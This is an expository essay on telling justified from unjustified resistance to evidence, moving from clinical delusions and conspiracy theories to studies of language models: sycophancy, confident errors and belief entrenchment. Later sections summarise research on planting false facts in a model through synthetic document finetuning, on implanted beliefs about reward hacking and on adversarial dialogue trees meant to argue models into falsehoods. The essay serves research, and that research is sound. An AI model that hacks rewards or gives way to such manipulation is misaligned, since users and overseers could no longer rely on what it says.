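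Flores's cases show that many delusions are less fixed than their definition implies, but not that every patient has the capacity to revise them. Almost any failure to respond to evidence could be explained by saying that something masks this capacity, so the claim needs an independent test, such as removing a suspected mask and seeing whether the patient then responds to evidence that made no difference before. Antipsychotic drugs could make this test possible because they dampen the experiences in which everything seems significant. If the drug alone ended the delusion, we would learn little about whether the patient can respond to evidence. If the drug worked much better with contrary evidence than without it, that would support Flores. While the capacity is masked, the belief is still firmer than the evidence warrants, so the masking does not excuse it.

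### Traces an observer could look for

Several of these mechanisms predict something that an outsider could measure, although each measurement has a rival explanation.

| Mechanism | Possible trace | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| First factor in Capgras delusion | Skin response does not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones | Some people with prefrontal damage show this without any delusion |
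| Overrated prediction errors | The brain responds to expected outcomes almost as strongly as to surprising ones | It explains how a belief starts better than why it stays |
| Circular inference | The log-odds of an answer move further than those of the evidence | It requires evidence of known strength, and healthy people show it mildly |
| Trapped prior | The same harmless experience strengthens an intense fear and weakens a mild one | Immersion may be distressing in itself, whatever the dog does |
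| Self-protection | Resistance rises with how much the person identifies with the belief, at equal credence | People may also know more arguments for beliefs they identify with |
| Masked capacity | Old evidence starts to work once the mask is gone | The belief may have been fading anyway |

The second factor in Capgras delusion is missing from the table because theorists have not agreed on what it is or how to measure it.

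Another possible trace is a person's *volatility prior*, or how unpredictable they expect their surroundings to be. AlphaGalileo's *Research Points to New Therapies to Lessen the Severity of Delusions* (2026) reports that patients whose delusions eased more during recovery from an acute psychotic episode also tended to show larger drops in their volatility prior. The study does not establish which change caused the other. The link is also puzzling because, on the face of it, people who expect frequent change should revise their beliefs more quickly.

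An overly precise prior may not show in how a person responds now. The person who overrated one stare handles every friendly meeting correctly, so testing those responses would find nothing wrong. To detect the error, an observer would have to find out that the suspicion began with a stare and how much weight the person gave it.

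## Tests of what is believed

An observer who cannot find out how a suspicion began can still examine the suspicion itself. For example, if someone is certain that the neighbours are replacing the pigeons with cameras, the claim alone may seem to show that something has gone wrong. Tests of content are the easiest of the four kinds to apply because they require only a statement of the belief. The weakest tests are whether the belief is false or strange. A stronger test is whether its content would explain away any evidence against it.

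### False beliefs

British doctors were using the word "delusion" for wrong beliefs by about 1850. In 1913 the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers listed three practical signs of delusion: certainty, resistance to correction, and false or impossible content. Judging content appeals to clinicians because they can often recognise an absurd claim at the first interview, but can rarely reconstruct the years of experience behind it. Jaspers nevertheless thought it "superficial and wrong" to define a delusion simply as a false belief that nobody can correct.

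Falsity is not a reliable test of whether a belief is unjustified. A patient whose suspicions about their spouse turn out to be partly true can still have a delusion, and a commuter who trusts a timetable that is wrong can have a false belief without having reasoned badly. Unsupported beliefs are still more often false than supported ones. Suppose people hold 10,000 beliefs with great confidence and 500 of them are unfounded. If half of the unfounded beliefs and 5% of the others are false, there are 725 false beliefs, of which 250 are unfounded.

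That makes 250 false beliefs that are unfounded and 475 that are well founded. Learning that a belief is false multiplies the odds that it is unfounded by ten, from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, but about two thirds of the false beliefs are still well founded. The test also misses the 250 unfounded beliefs that happen to be true, and the judge must already know the truth to apply it.

### Strange beliefs on good authority

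Testing for bizarreness seems to avoid that last problem, since people can find a claim bizarre without investigating it. DSM-5 calls a delusion bizarre if it is clearly implausible, does not come from ordinary experience, and makes no sense to people from the same culture. But plausibility depends on a person's other beliefs, many of which come from other people.

In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Levy (2024) uses two beliefs about COVID vaccines to argue that a belief's bizarreness is "an unreliable guide to whether it was acquired rationally". Some people think the vaccines are more dangerous than the disease. They can cite a small minority of qualified doctors and scientists who agree, and they may regard the majority as compromised. Levy thinks such people may hold the belief rationally. Others think the vaccines contain microchips that 5G networks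 will activate. That idea spread through social media, and even the people who repeat it could hardly regard its sources as experts. The important difference is who vouches for each claim, which can't be determined from the claim alone.

A person need not start with bizarre beliefs to trust bizarre sources. In a constructed case, a child gives a credence of 1% to the idea that spirits cause fevers. Three adults who have been right about nearly everything else tell her that spirits do cause them, and she reasonably thinks each adult is ten times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Her credence should rise to 91% if she also takes the adults to be independent, but only to 9% if all three are repeating what one healer told them. An observer cannot tell from any fact about spirits which figure is right.

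Levy also counts the popularity of a belief such as astrology as some evidence for it, though believers who learned it from one another do not provide independent evidence.

Reliance on testimony cannot justify every belief. Levy's limiting case is the belief that the Earth is flat, which contradicts a deep and broad consensus as well as evidence that anyone can check. Levy questions whether the people who profess this belief actually hold it. Some people profess a belief to show loyalty. When researchers showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations, 15% of Donald Trump's voters said that the crowd at his was larger, though it was plainly smaller. Other people profess a belief as a joke. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that around 4% of people will say yes when asked whether lizardmen rule the world, though Levy doubts that the figure is constant.

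If 4% of respondents say yes to a claim for fun and 1% sincerely believe it, four in five apparent believers are joking. If 4% still say yes for fun but 40% sincerely believe the claim, one in eleven is joking. The stranger the claim, the less safely an observer can assume that a yes reflects a belief. A third possibility is what Levy calls "shmeliefs", states that begin in imaginative play and that people mistake for their own beliefs. Levy thinks they exist but are rarer than other philosophers suggest. Someone with a shmelief may ignore contrary evidence because they have no belief for it to change.

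### Theories that predict missing evidence

A trusted source can also warn its audience that others will contradict it. When they do, the audience is not surprised and gives the contradiction less weight. Some beliefs include this warning as part of their content.

Boudry and Hofhuis (2024), in *On epistemic black holes*, describe belief systems about intelligent agents who deliberately avoid detection and so sabotage any investigation into their existence. Such belief systems are *self-sealing* because they predict that evidence for them will be missing, and even that evidence against them will appear, which explains away in advance whatever would count against them. Unfounded conspiracy theories are the most obvious examples, but the paper also discusses witchcraft beliefs and Freudian psychoanalysis.

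Likelihood ratios show how far a theory can be protected from contrary evidence. Let *h* be the probability of some observation if the theory is true, and *n* its probability if the theory is false. Making the observation multiplies the odds on the theory by *h*/*n*. Looking for it and not finding it multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *n*). If one of these ratios is above 1, the other must be below 1. A believer who takes an official denial as a sign of guilt must therefore take the absence of a denial as a sign of innocence. The theory is best protected when *h* equals *n*, because then neither result changes the odds.

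A theory is sealed only if it gives each result about the same probability as its rivals do; allowing both results isn't enough. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads and tails the same probability, but twenty heads in a row would count heavily against it, because the rival hypothesis that the coin has two heads predicted them.

Suppose investigators search a ministry's archives five times for evidence of a plot. If there was a plot by ordinary conspirators, each search has a 60% chance of finding incriminating documents. The chance is 1% either if there was no plot or if the conspirators were flawless, to allow for forgeries and misreadings. The searches are independent given each hypothesis, and all five find nothing.

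| | Credence before | Chance that all five searches find nothing | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 0.50 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| Plot by ordinary conspirators | 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Plot by flawless conspirators | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.090 |

Credence in a plot of some kind falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and nearly all of what remains is on the flawless version. Credence in that version rose a little when the ordinary version failed, but its odds against "no plot" stayed at 1 to 10, so no number of searches could refute it or raise credence in it above 1/11. (The "hell" environment in AIXI's dogmatic prior was irrefutable in the same way.) If someone retreats from ordinary to flawless conspirators and remains 95% sure of a plot, that confidence must come from the prior, from evidence of another kind, or from a mistake, since the searches can't justify it.

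### Why real plots leave traces

Detectives and historians uncover plots, so a theory about conspirators need not be sealed against evidence. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) explains how such theories differ from sealed ones, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. A single event usually has many separate effects, any few of which are enough to reveal it. A burglar leaves footprints, fingerprints and disturbed dust, and wiping away one leaves the others. A plot involving many people over many months leaves far more traces. By the evening of 11 September 2001, the CIA could tell the president that al-Qaeda was behind that day's attacks, and later evidence of many kinds supported the same conclusion.

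The rival theory, that the American government demolished the Twin Towers with explosives, would have required weeks or months of preparation by dozens or hundreds of people. Thousands of motivated people have searched for documents, phone records or confessions and found none. If the theory were true, they would very probably have found some, so their failure counts strongly against it.

The significance of missing evidence also depends on time. Soon after an event, it shows little because nobody has looked properly. As searches continue to fail, the believer must either give up the theory or suppose that the investigators were also part of the plot. A larger plot should have left more traces, and explaining their absence requires a still larger plot. Boudry's rule of thumb is to reject a conspiracy hypothesis once defending it requires making the conspirators "preternaturally intelligent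 and powerful". The rule is stricter in open societies than in dictatorships because witnesses can speak more safely.

Boudry recognises a weakness in this argument. We know only about the conspiracies that somebody exposed, so we cannot learn from the historical record how many succeeded completely. Lewis's principle makes a large plot that leaves no trace improbable, but it doesn't determine exact figures such as the 1% and 60% in the example above.

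Boudry also argues that people can easily produce such theories. They treat the official account as a cover story, collect its gaps, and ask who benefited. They then take missing evidence as a sign of how well the culprits hid, and dismiss contrary evidence as planted and critics as accomplices. This method works even for events that really were conspiracies. In one theory about Watergate, President Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the affair. Since a popular conspiracy theory will follow almost any major event, whether or not there was a hidden plot, its existence has a likelihood ratio near 1. This is a good reason not to count popularity as support. But it doesn't lower the prior, so Boudry's initial suspicion is only as strong as the case for thinking hidden plots are rare.

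The recipe also produces incompatible results. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy. When asked who was behind it, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA and 5% Cuba, and smaller groups named the Soviet Union, the Ku Klux Klan or Vice-President Johnson. Unless several of these parties worked together, most of the people who named one are wrong.

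### The particularist reply

Many philosophers reject any general test of this kind. *Particularists* hold that each conspiracy theory must be judged on its own evidence, because real conspirators hide what they do. Brian Keeley points out that if someone is feeding an investigator misleading data, the investigator is not making an arbitrary excuse by supposing so. Early allegations about Watergate and the Iran–Contra affair were dismissed as conspiracy theories and later became accepted history. An investigator who dropped the allegations at the first sign of concealment would have missed both scandals.

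Particularists can add that every theory has ways to survive contrary evidence, as Newton's did when astronomers explained the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet. The theories someone could fit to the evidence need not be equally well supported, since they start with different priors. A story in which five scientists falsify a drug trial and their employer looks away doesn't require superhuman conspirators. One person can also be willing to revise a story that another refuses to revise, and people can defend an official account just as stubbornly.

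Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, defines a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy that the believer holds in a way that makes it immune to counter-evidence. Such beliefs are always irrational under this definition, but only because it concerns how people hold them. An observer therefore can't identify a conspiracy theory by its content alone and has to see how the believer responds to evidence.

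The reply does not fully answer the original objection. Napolitano argues that expecting some planted evidence cannot justify resisting all counter-evidence, and a calculation supports this. Suppose a record clearing the accused would turn up 90% of the time if they were innocent, and that they would manage to forge one 30% of the time if they were guilty. Finding such a record should still divide the odds of guilt by three. It would be worthless as evidence only if guilty people could forge one as often as innocent people would have a genuine one, and a believer who assumes this needs evidence for it.

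Philosophers still disagree about how far one can generalise about conspiracy theories. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, and argues that particularism conflicts with even this moderate claim. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, think the existing dispute is verbal, because each side is right about what it calls "conspiracy theories", but they also defend a version in which the two sides really disagree.

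In judging resistance, a theory's label matters less than whether someone holds a self-sealing theory with high credence. Someone can reasonably give a credence of 0.05 to an undetectable plot, but someone who gives it 0.95 needs to explain what raised the figure. The failure to find evidence cannot be the explanation. An insider's confession might be, if it is more probable under the theory than under its rivals. Self-sealing content is therefore a reason to ask what raised the credence, but particularists are right that the answer depends on the case.

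### Confident errors in language models

Researchers have also applied a content test to language models. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *delusions*, by analogy with psychiatry, for some *hallucinations*, which are false answers that sound plausible. A hallucination counts as a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions.

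Confidence was measured in three ways. The first uses the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The second is how often the model's answers agree when the question is repeated. The third is the model's evaluation of its own answer, which took three forms: the probability it gives to the answer being true (called P(True)), a confidence figure stated with the answer, and one stated afterwards. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models had an error rate of 24.7%, against 39.8% for the smaller. The rate of delusions depended heavily on which measure of confidence was used.

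| Measure of confidence | 7B model: share of all answers | 7B model: share of errors | 72B model: share of all answers | 72B model: share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 8.3% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 12.8% | 32.1% | 10.4% | 41.9% |
| P(True) | 19.4% | 48.6% | 17.8% | 71.9% |
| Figure stated with the answer | 31.0% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 29.8% |
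| Figure stated afterwards | 30.6% | 76.7% | 7.0% | 28.1% |

7B and 72B stand for roughly 7 and 72 billion adjustable parameters. Delusions made up a smaller share of the larger model's answers on every measure. They made up a larger share of its errors than of the smaller model's on the first three measures, but a much smaller share on the stated figures. Other models varied as much, with delusions ranging from 5.8% to 19.9% of all answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.6% to 13.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 7.9% to 42.4% for Mistral-7B.

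Some of this variation may come from the threshold. A model might state 95% confidence in nine answers out of ten and 50% in the tenth, regardless of whether they are right. Its average confidence in correct answers would be 90.5%, so nine tenths of its errors would be above the threshold and count as delusions, even though its stated confidence was uninformative. Mistral's stated confidence is above the threshold for about 92% of its errors, which may be better evidence that its stated confidence is uninformative than that the model is deluded.

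Models did resist correction more on errors they had made confidently, known as delusions. Xu and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong, using a balanced mixture of confident and less confident errors. After training, the models still said "I don't know" less often to the questions they had got confidently wrong. When asked to reflect on their earlier answers, they also kept their delusions more often than their other errors.

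But these comparisons are between confident errors and hesitant ones. A model with good grounds for a correct answer should also keep it when merely asked to think again, since the request contains almost no evidence. It would be better to compare confident errors with correct answers held at the same confidence, but the reported results do not include that comparison.

When the researchers gave three models 20 relevant passages for each TriviaQA question, however, delusions (confident errors) fell by 65% to 72% and ordinary errors by 55% to 69%. By this measure, evidence reduced confident errors about as much as hesitant ones, although the word "delusion" suggests resistance to evidence.

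Some of these delusions may have been supported by the training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on questions about invented entities and made some of the training answers wrong. Confident errors increased faster when the wrong answers agreed with one another than when they were scattered. A model that has seen the same wrong answer many times, and little else, is like the commuter in that it drew the conclusion its sources supported, though the sources were wrong. Where the data contained no deliberate errors, each delusion had on average 27 similar training questions with an identical answer, and removing the most similar ones reduced delusions from 0.7% to 0.1% of answers. Those errors look more like confusion between neighbouring facts, but the definition of delusion covers both kinds.

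The test also needs an answer key. TriviaQA and ALCUNA, an existing collection of questions about invented entities, both come with one. Without a key, nobody can sort confident answers into knowledge and delusion, and errors in the key would cause answers to be misclassified.

### When the system knows more than its judges

In October 2026 a language model contradicted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would have been the standard entry in such a key. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether a set of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, and the hypothesis was that the time any method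 needs in the worst case also grows exponentially with the number of switches. 许 (2026) wrote in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, that the hypothesis had supported work in computer science for nearly 30 years.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. If a model had asserted a month earlier, with high confidence and no proof, that the hypothesis was false, a judge relying on expert opinion would have marked the answer wrong, and the definition above would have classified it as a delusion.

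Practical experience could not have corrected the judge. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm that achieves the main result tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm is therefore no faster than the old method on any puzzle that anyone could run it on. Trials on such puzzles would have given the same results whether the hypothesis was true or false, so their likelihood ratio was 1.

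Only a proof could settle the matter, and OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a successful check is a million times more probable when the theorem is true than when it is false, even someone who gave the hypothesis odds of 999 to 1 in its favor should abandon it, because the odds are then about 1,000 to 1 against it. People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its authors intend, as the newsletter Popular AI pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Szeider did so and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on the running time that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

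The researchers who had relied on the hypothesis had made a reasonable assumption until a proof refuted it, so they were not deluded either. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and presenting the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. Impagliazzo found the first version unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before publication. No comparable checker exists for claims about impostors, unfaithful spouses or secret plots.

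## Tests of how a belief responds to challenge

A proof checker cannot determine whether a spouse is an impostor, but anyone can present the believer with contrary evidence and observe the response. A single test reveals little, because the learner who read one report ten times handled the first contrary report exactly as well as the learner who read ten independent reports.

### Weak and strong evidence against the same belief

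A more informative test compares how far the same belief shifts under a weak challenge and under a strong one. Suppose four people each have a credence of 0.9 that a restaurant opens on Sundays. The weak challenge is a stranger's vague memory of finding it closed on a Sunday, which is 1.5 times as likely if the restaurant is closed on Sundays as if it is open. The strong challenge is a photograph of the notice on the door, which is 36 times as likely if it is closed. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of 9 to 1 that it opens should fall to 6 to 1 after the weak challenge alone, and to 1 to 4 after the strong challenge alone.

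| | Credence after the weak challenge | Credence after the strong challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Never moves | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives way to any objection | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Responds to tone (the stranger was emphatic) | 0.20 | 0.86 |

The test needs both a weak and a strong challenge, because a person who never changes their mind looks almost ideal if given only the weak one, and a person who gives way to anything looks perfect if given only the strong one. Language models suit this design because an experimenter can restart the conversation and give each challenge to the same model in the same state, whereas a person remembers the first challenge when given the second.

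The examiner has to know how strong each challenge is as evidence, which can be hard to judge even for a bare "Are you sure?". Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the answer. A model that was 99% sure should drop only to 97%, but one that was 70% sure should drop to 44% and change its answer.

Studies of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often report a single rate at which models give in. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) splits this rate into two cases. On logic puzzles that models could reliably solve, they conceded to a mistaken user in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%). On puzzles they could not solve, they conceded in 114 of 321 (35.5%). Claude Sonnet 5 conceded in 1 of 80 conversations of the first kind and 13 of 24 of the second. With maximum reasoning,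 it solved all the puzzles at the first turn, up from 69.9%, so it had no reason to defer. Following a confident user without having an answer is more defensible than abandoning a solution, but it is justified only if confident users are usually right.

Another requirement does not depend on the strength of the challenge. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that, on average, a model should not defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model that violates this requirement is flawed, however much deference its users want. But a model that always defers or never defers would still meet it.

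### Training a model both to yield and to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used training to teach both resistance to falsehoods and acceptance of corrections. They had two small models argue over trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply on whether it contained a correct answer and whether it led to correct answers later in the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from cases of resisting a falsehood, another only from cases of accepting a correction, and a third from an equal mixture. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new conversations, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance.

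| Extra training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Tests that measured only resistance would have made the version trained only to resist look better than it was. It adopted 15% of a separate set of persuasive falsehoods, compared with 23% for the version with balanced training and 61% for the original model. When a user asked whether it was sure, its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but it started at just 43.9% because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. When asked the same question, the original model dropped from 73.1% to 40.1%, and the balanced version stayed at about 73%.

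Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the balanced 8B model's decisions to switch or stay, almost entirely from how probable the model itself found the two answers. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference, and neither did whether the proposed answer was correct. Relying on its own probabilities is reasonable for a model that judges plausibility well, but a model that is confidently wrong would reject the correction by the same rule.

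The training also rewards correct answers whether or not they are justified. It would reward the student for ignoring two staff members who were wrong about the last train, even though the student should have become less sure.

### Moving by the right amount

Checking whether an answer flips only crudely measures how far a credence has moved. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) therefore tracks beliefs turn by turn to find when they begin to erode. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) examine whether each change is the right size.

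Each of Igoe and colleagues' cases concerns a biological hypothesis, such as whether a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model states a probability that the hypothesis is true, then sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a new probability after each. The researchers know the right answer because another experiment, hidden from the model, tested the hypothesis directly.

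Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of each result, so the right size of the updates has to be inferred from the outcomes. Cases in which a model multiplied its odds by ten can be compared with cases that started at a similar credence but in which it hardly changed its odds. If the updates are the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times higher in the first group. The slope β relates the actual changes to the stated ones on a logarithmic scale. It is 1 if the updates are right on average, below 1 if they are too large and above 1 if they are too small.

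Every model had a β below 1. For Qwen3, an open model, it was 0.13 when the model answered without reasoning, so a tenfold rise in its stated odds went with a rise of only about a third in the actual odds. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, but less. Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with a reward that is highest, on average, for stating the true probability. This raised β to 0.89, the only value whose margin of error included 1. Another trained version made the best forecasts but had a β of only 0.41, so a learner can forecast well even when its updates are too large.

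An average of this kind can hide two opposite faults. A learner that overreacts to welcome news and underreacts to unwelcome news could have a β of 1. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pair of opposite faults in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models grew more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them resist changing it. But they also gave advice against their answer far more weight than advice in its favour, a pattern that Bayesian updating does not produce.

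### How many observations a belief is worth

For an ideal learner, the size of the response would also show how much evidence the belief was based on. Suppose a learner who initially knows nothing about a coin has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses. The right credence that the next toss will be heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the credence to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

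Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure a belief's *weight*, the number of new observations it is worth. They gave nine open models evidence from 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of the outcomes or as a summary such as "35 heads and 29 tails", then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. For an ideal learner, the weight equals the number of tosses it has seen, whichever way they were presented.

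The two forms contain the same evidence about the coin, but the models responded to them differently. The researchers first compared six of the models in cases where the list and the summary had produced almost the same estimate. In four models, sixteen more tosses moved the estimate based on the summary 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth model, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far. Across all nine models and two ways of asking, the models gave the list the weight of between 20 and 53 observations and the summary the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

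Anyone who inferred the amount of evidence from a model's resistance could therefore overestimate or underestimate it by a large factor. The error mostly disappeared when models reasoned first and wrote out the running totals. In the three models tested this way, the list and the summary were each worth 58 to 67 observations. Li and colleagues conclude that the models recover the count of their evidence imperfectly by rereading the text, rather than storing it. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

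Coins are convenient for these tests because the right answer is known, but nobody can calculate how much weight a belief should have on a question such as whether a minister will resign.

### Drifting towards one's own view

The martingale property, by which a credence must equal the average of its possible later values, offers a test for such questions. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that they have an infection will, after the test described earlier, move to 0.31 with probability 0.26 or to 0.027 with probability 0.74. The average is 0.1, as it should be. If they could predict that the result would make them more confident, they should be more confident already. Written out, with *b* for the present credence and Δ*b* for the coming change:

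E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0 for every *p* between 0 and 1

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Martingale Score*. They collect a model's first and later credences on many questions and fit a line that uses the first credence to predict the change. The slope of that line, the Martingale Score, should be zero. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which they call *belief entrenchment* (unrelated to the AGM entrenchment ordering). With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average gain 0.06 per step relative to one that starts at 0.2.

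The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to favour their first view. They either reasoned step by step (*chain of thought*) or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly each step expressed the belief.

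With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. The three exceptions were all for paper reviews under the instruction to favour the first view, where one would expect the strongest drift. Average scores were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking for critical thinking made little difference overall. Debate seemed to help with forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

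The score was also somewhat related to accuracy. In forecasting, combinations of model and prompt with scores further from zero made worse predictions. With chain of thought, those near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

The score is a limited test of justified resistance because it detects drift in one direction but not general sluggishness or overreaction. A learner that never changes any belief gets a perfect zero, because every Δ*b* is zero. So does one that always moves half as far as it should, provided its first credences were right. In the infection example, such a learner would move to 0.204 or 0.064, and the average would still be 0.1. β would reveal both sluggishness and overreaction, but only where someone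 eventually learns the answers.

A positive score can also come from a harmless cause, such as a model being too cautious at first. For example, a model might answer 0.7 on questions where the claim is true 80% of the time and 0.3 where it is true 20% of the time, then move to 0.8 and 0.2 after reasoning. Its Martingale Score would be 0.5, far above any in the study, even though reasoning made every answer more accurate. The link with worse forecasts suggests that initial caution is not the main explanation in forecasting, but it could be for contested opinions, where nobody can check accuracy. The scores may also partly reflect how the study measured belief. People usually write more decisively as they approach a conclusion, and if models do the same, a judge that reads only the wording may record growing confidence where there is none.

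The experiments also measured how beliefs changed while a model reasoned, not how they responded to new outside evidence, which He and colleagues leave for later work. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same property to the sequence of answers a model generates for itself, and points out that the property guarantees the model's belief will settle on some limit. That limit need not be accurate. For example, a model that starts with a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood and stays there satisfies the property.

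### False facts that survive a debate

Researchers can make such a model on purpose, so they know exactly where its firm belief came from, which students of delusion never do. One crude way is to alter the model's internal activity while it reads. Li and colleagues changed the answers of two 8B models this way, and the new answers persisted after an irrelevant passage about a library. Sixteen coin tosses then removed most of the change, much more than they removed from beliefs based on real tosses. In a third model, the planted answer lasted about as well as a natural one.

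In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared more lasting methods. They gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were technical errors that sound right, and the least plausible contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. One method was to state the fact in the model's instructions. A second was to edit the parts of the network that store a related fact. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

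They define *belief depth* as how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, and they measure it in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and should take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
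- **Robustness:** whether the fact survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether a simple classifier that separates true from false statements by the model's internal activity puts the fact among the true ones.

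Facts from instructions influenced the model's work, but the model gave them up under pressure. The edited facts did badly on almost every test. Most facts from synthetic documents passed the tests of generality and robustness, and the models often argued against Claude, citing details from the invented documents. When the researchers repeated the training on Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, giving it more time to think made almost no difference. In one case it considered oven temperatures of 350°F and 450°F, acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice, and still chose 450°F.

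The implanted facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model would use the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly call the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The classifiers showed a similar division. Ordinary ones treated most of the implanted facts as true. Classifiers trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods in a smaller model caught most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

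A belief can thus resist self-scrutiny, debate and long reflection even when its only source is a set of documents that someone invented to produce it. The model's resistance is not obviously irrational, since it was trained on thousands of documents that agreed, and Claude offered arguments but no new observations. The beliefs that gave way were those that conflicted with most of what the model had already learned, as one would expect from a good reasoner. The model's mistake was to treat 40,000 documents as 40,000 sources when all of them elaborate one invented description, and a debate about cakes would not reveal that mistake.

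A belief can also pass these tests and still not influence everything it should. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts them to beliefs about *reward hacking* (earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and adds a test of whether a model judges its own reward hacking more favourably after the training. Models with the implanted beliefs still became more broadly misaligned when they learned to hack rewards.

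### Talking a model out of arithmetic

The implanted beliefs were false and mostly withstood challenge. Sokol and colleagues instead challenged true beliefs that hardly anyone doubts. They told models that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each model rejected the claim at first. The researchers then followed an *adversarial dialogue tree*, a plan in which each move depends on the model's last reply.

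The plan has four kinds of move. Epistemic moves are claims that the model knows nothing and only repeats its training data. Relational moves are appeals to friendship and trust. Concession moves use something the model has already admitted to demand more. Meta-argumentative moves are descriptions of the model's debating habits and accusations of evasion. None of them offers evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement about the truth.

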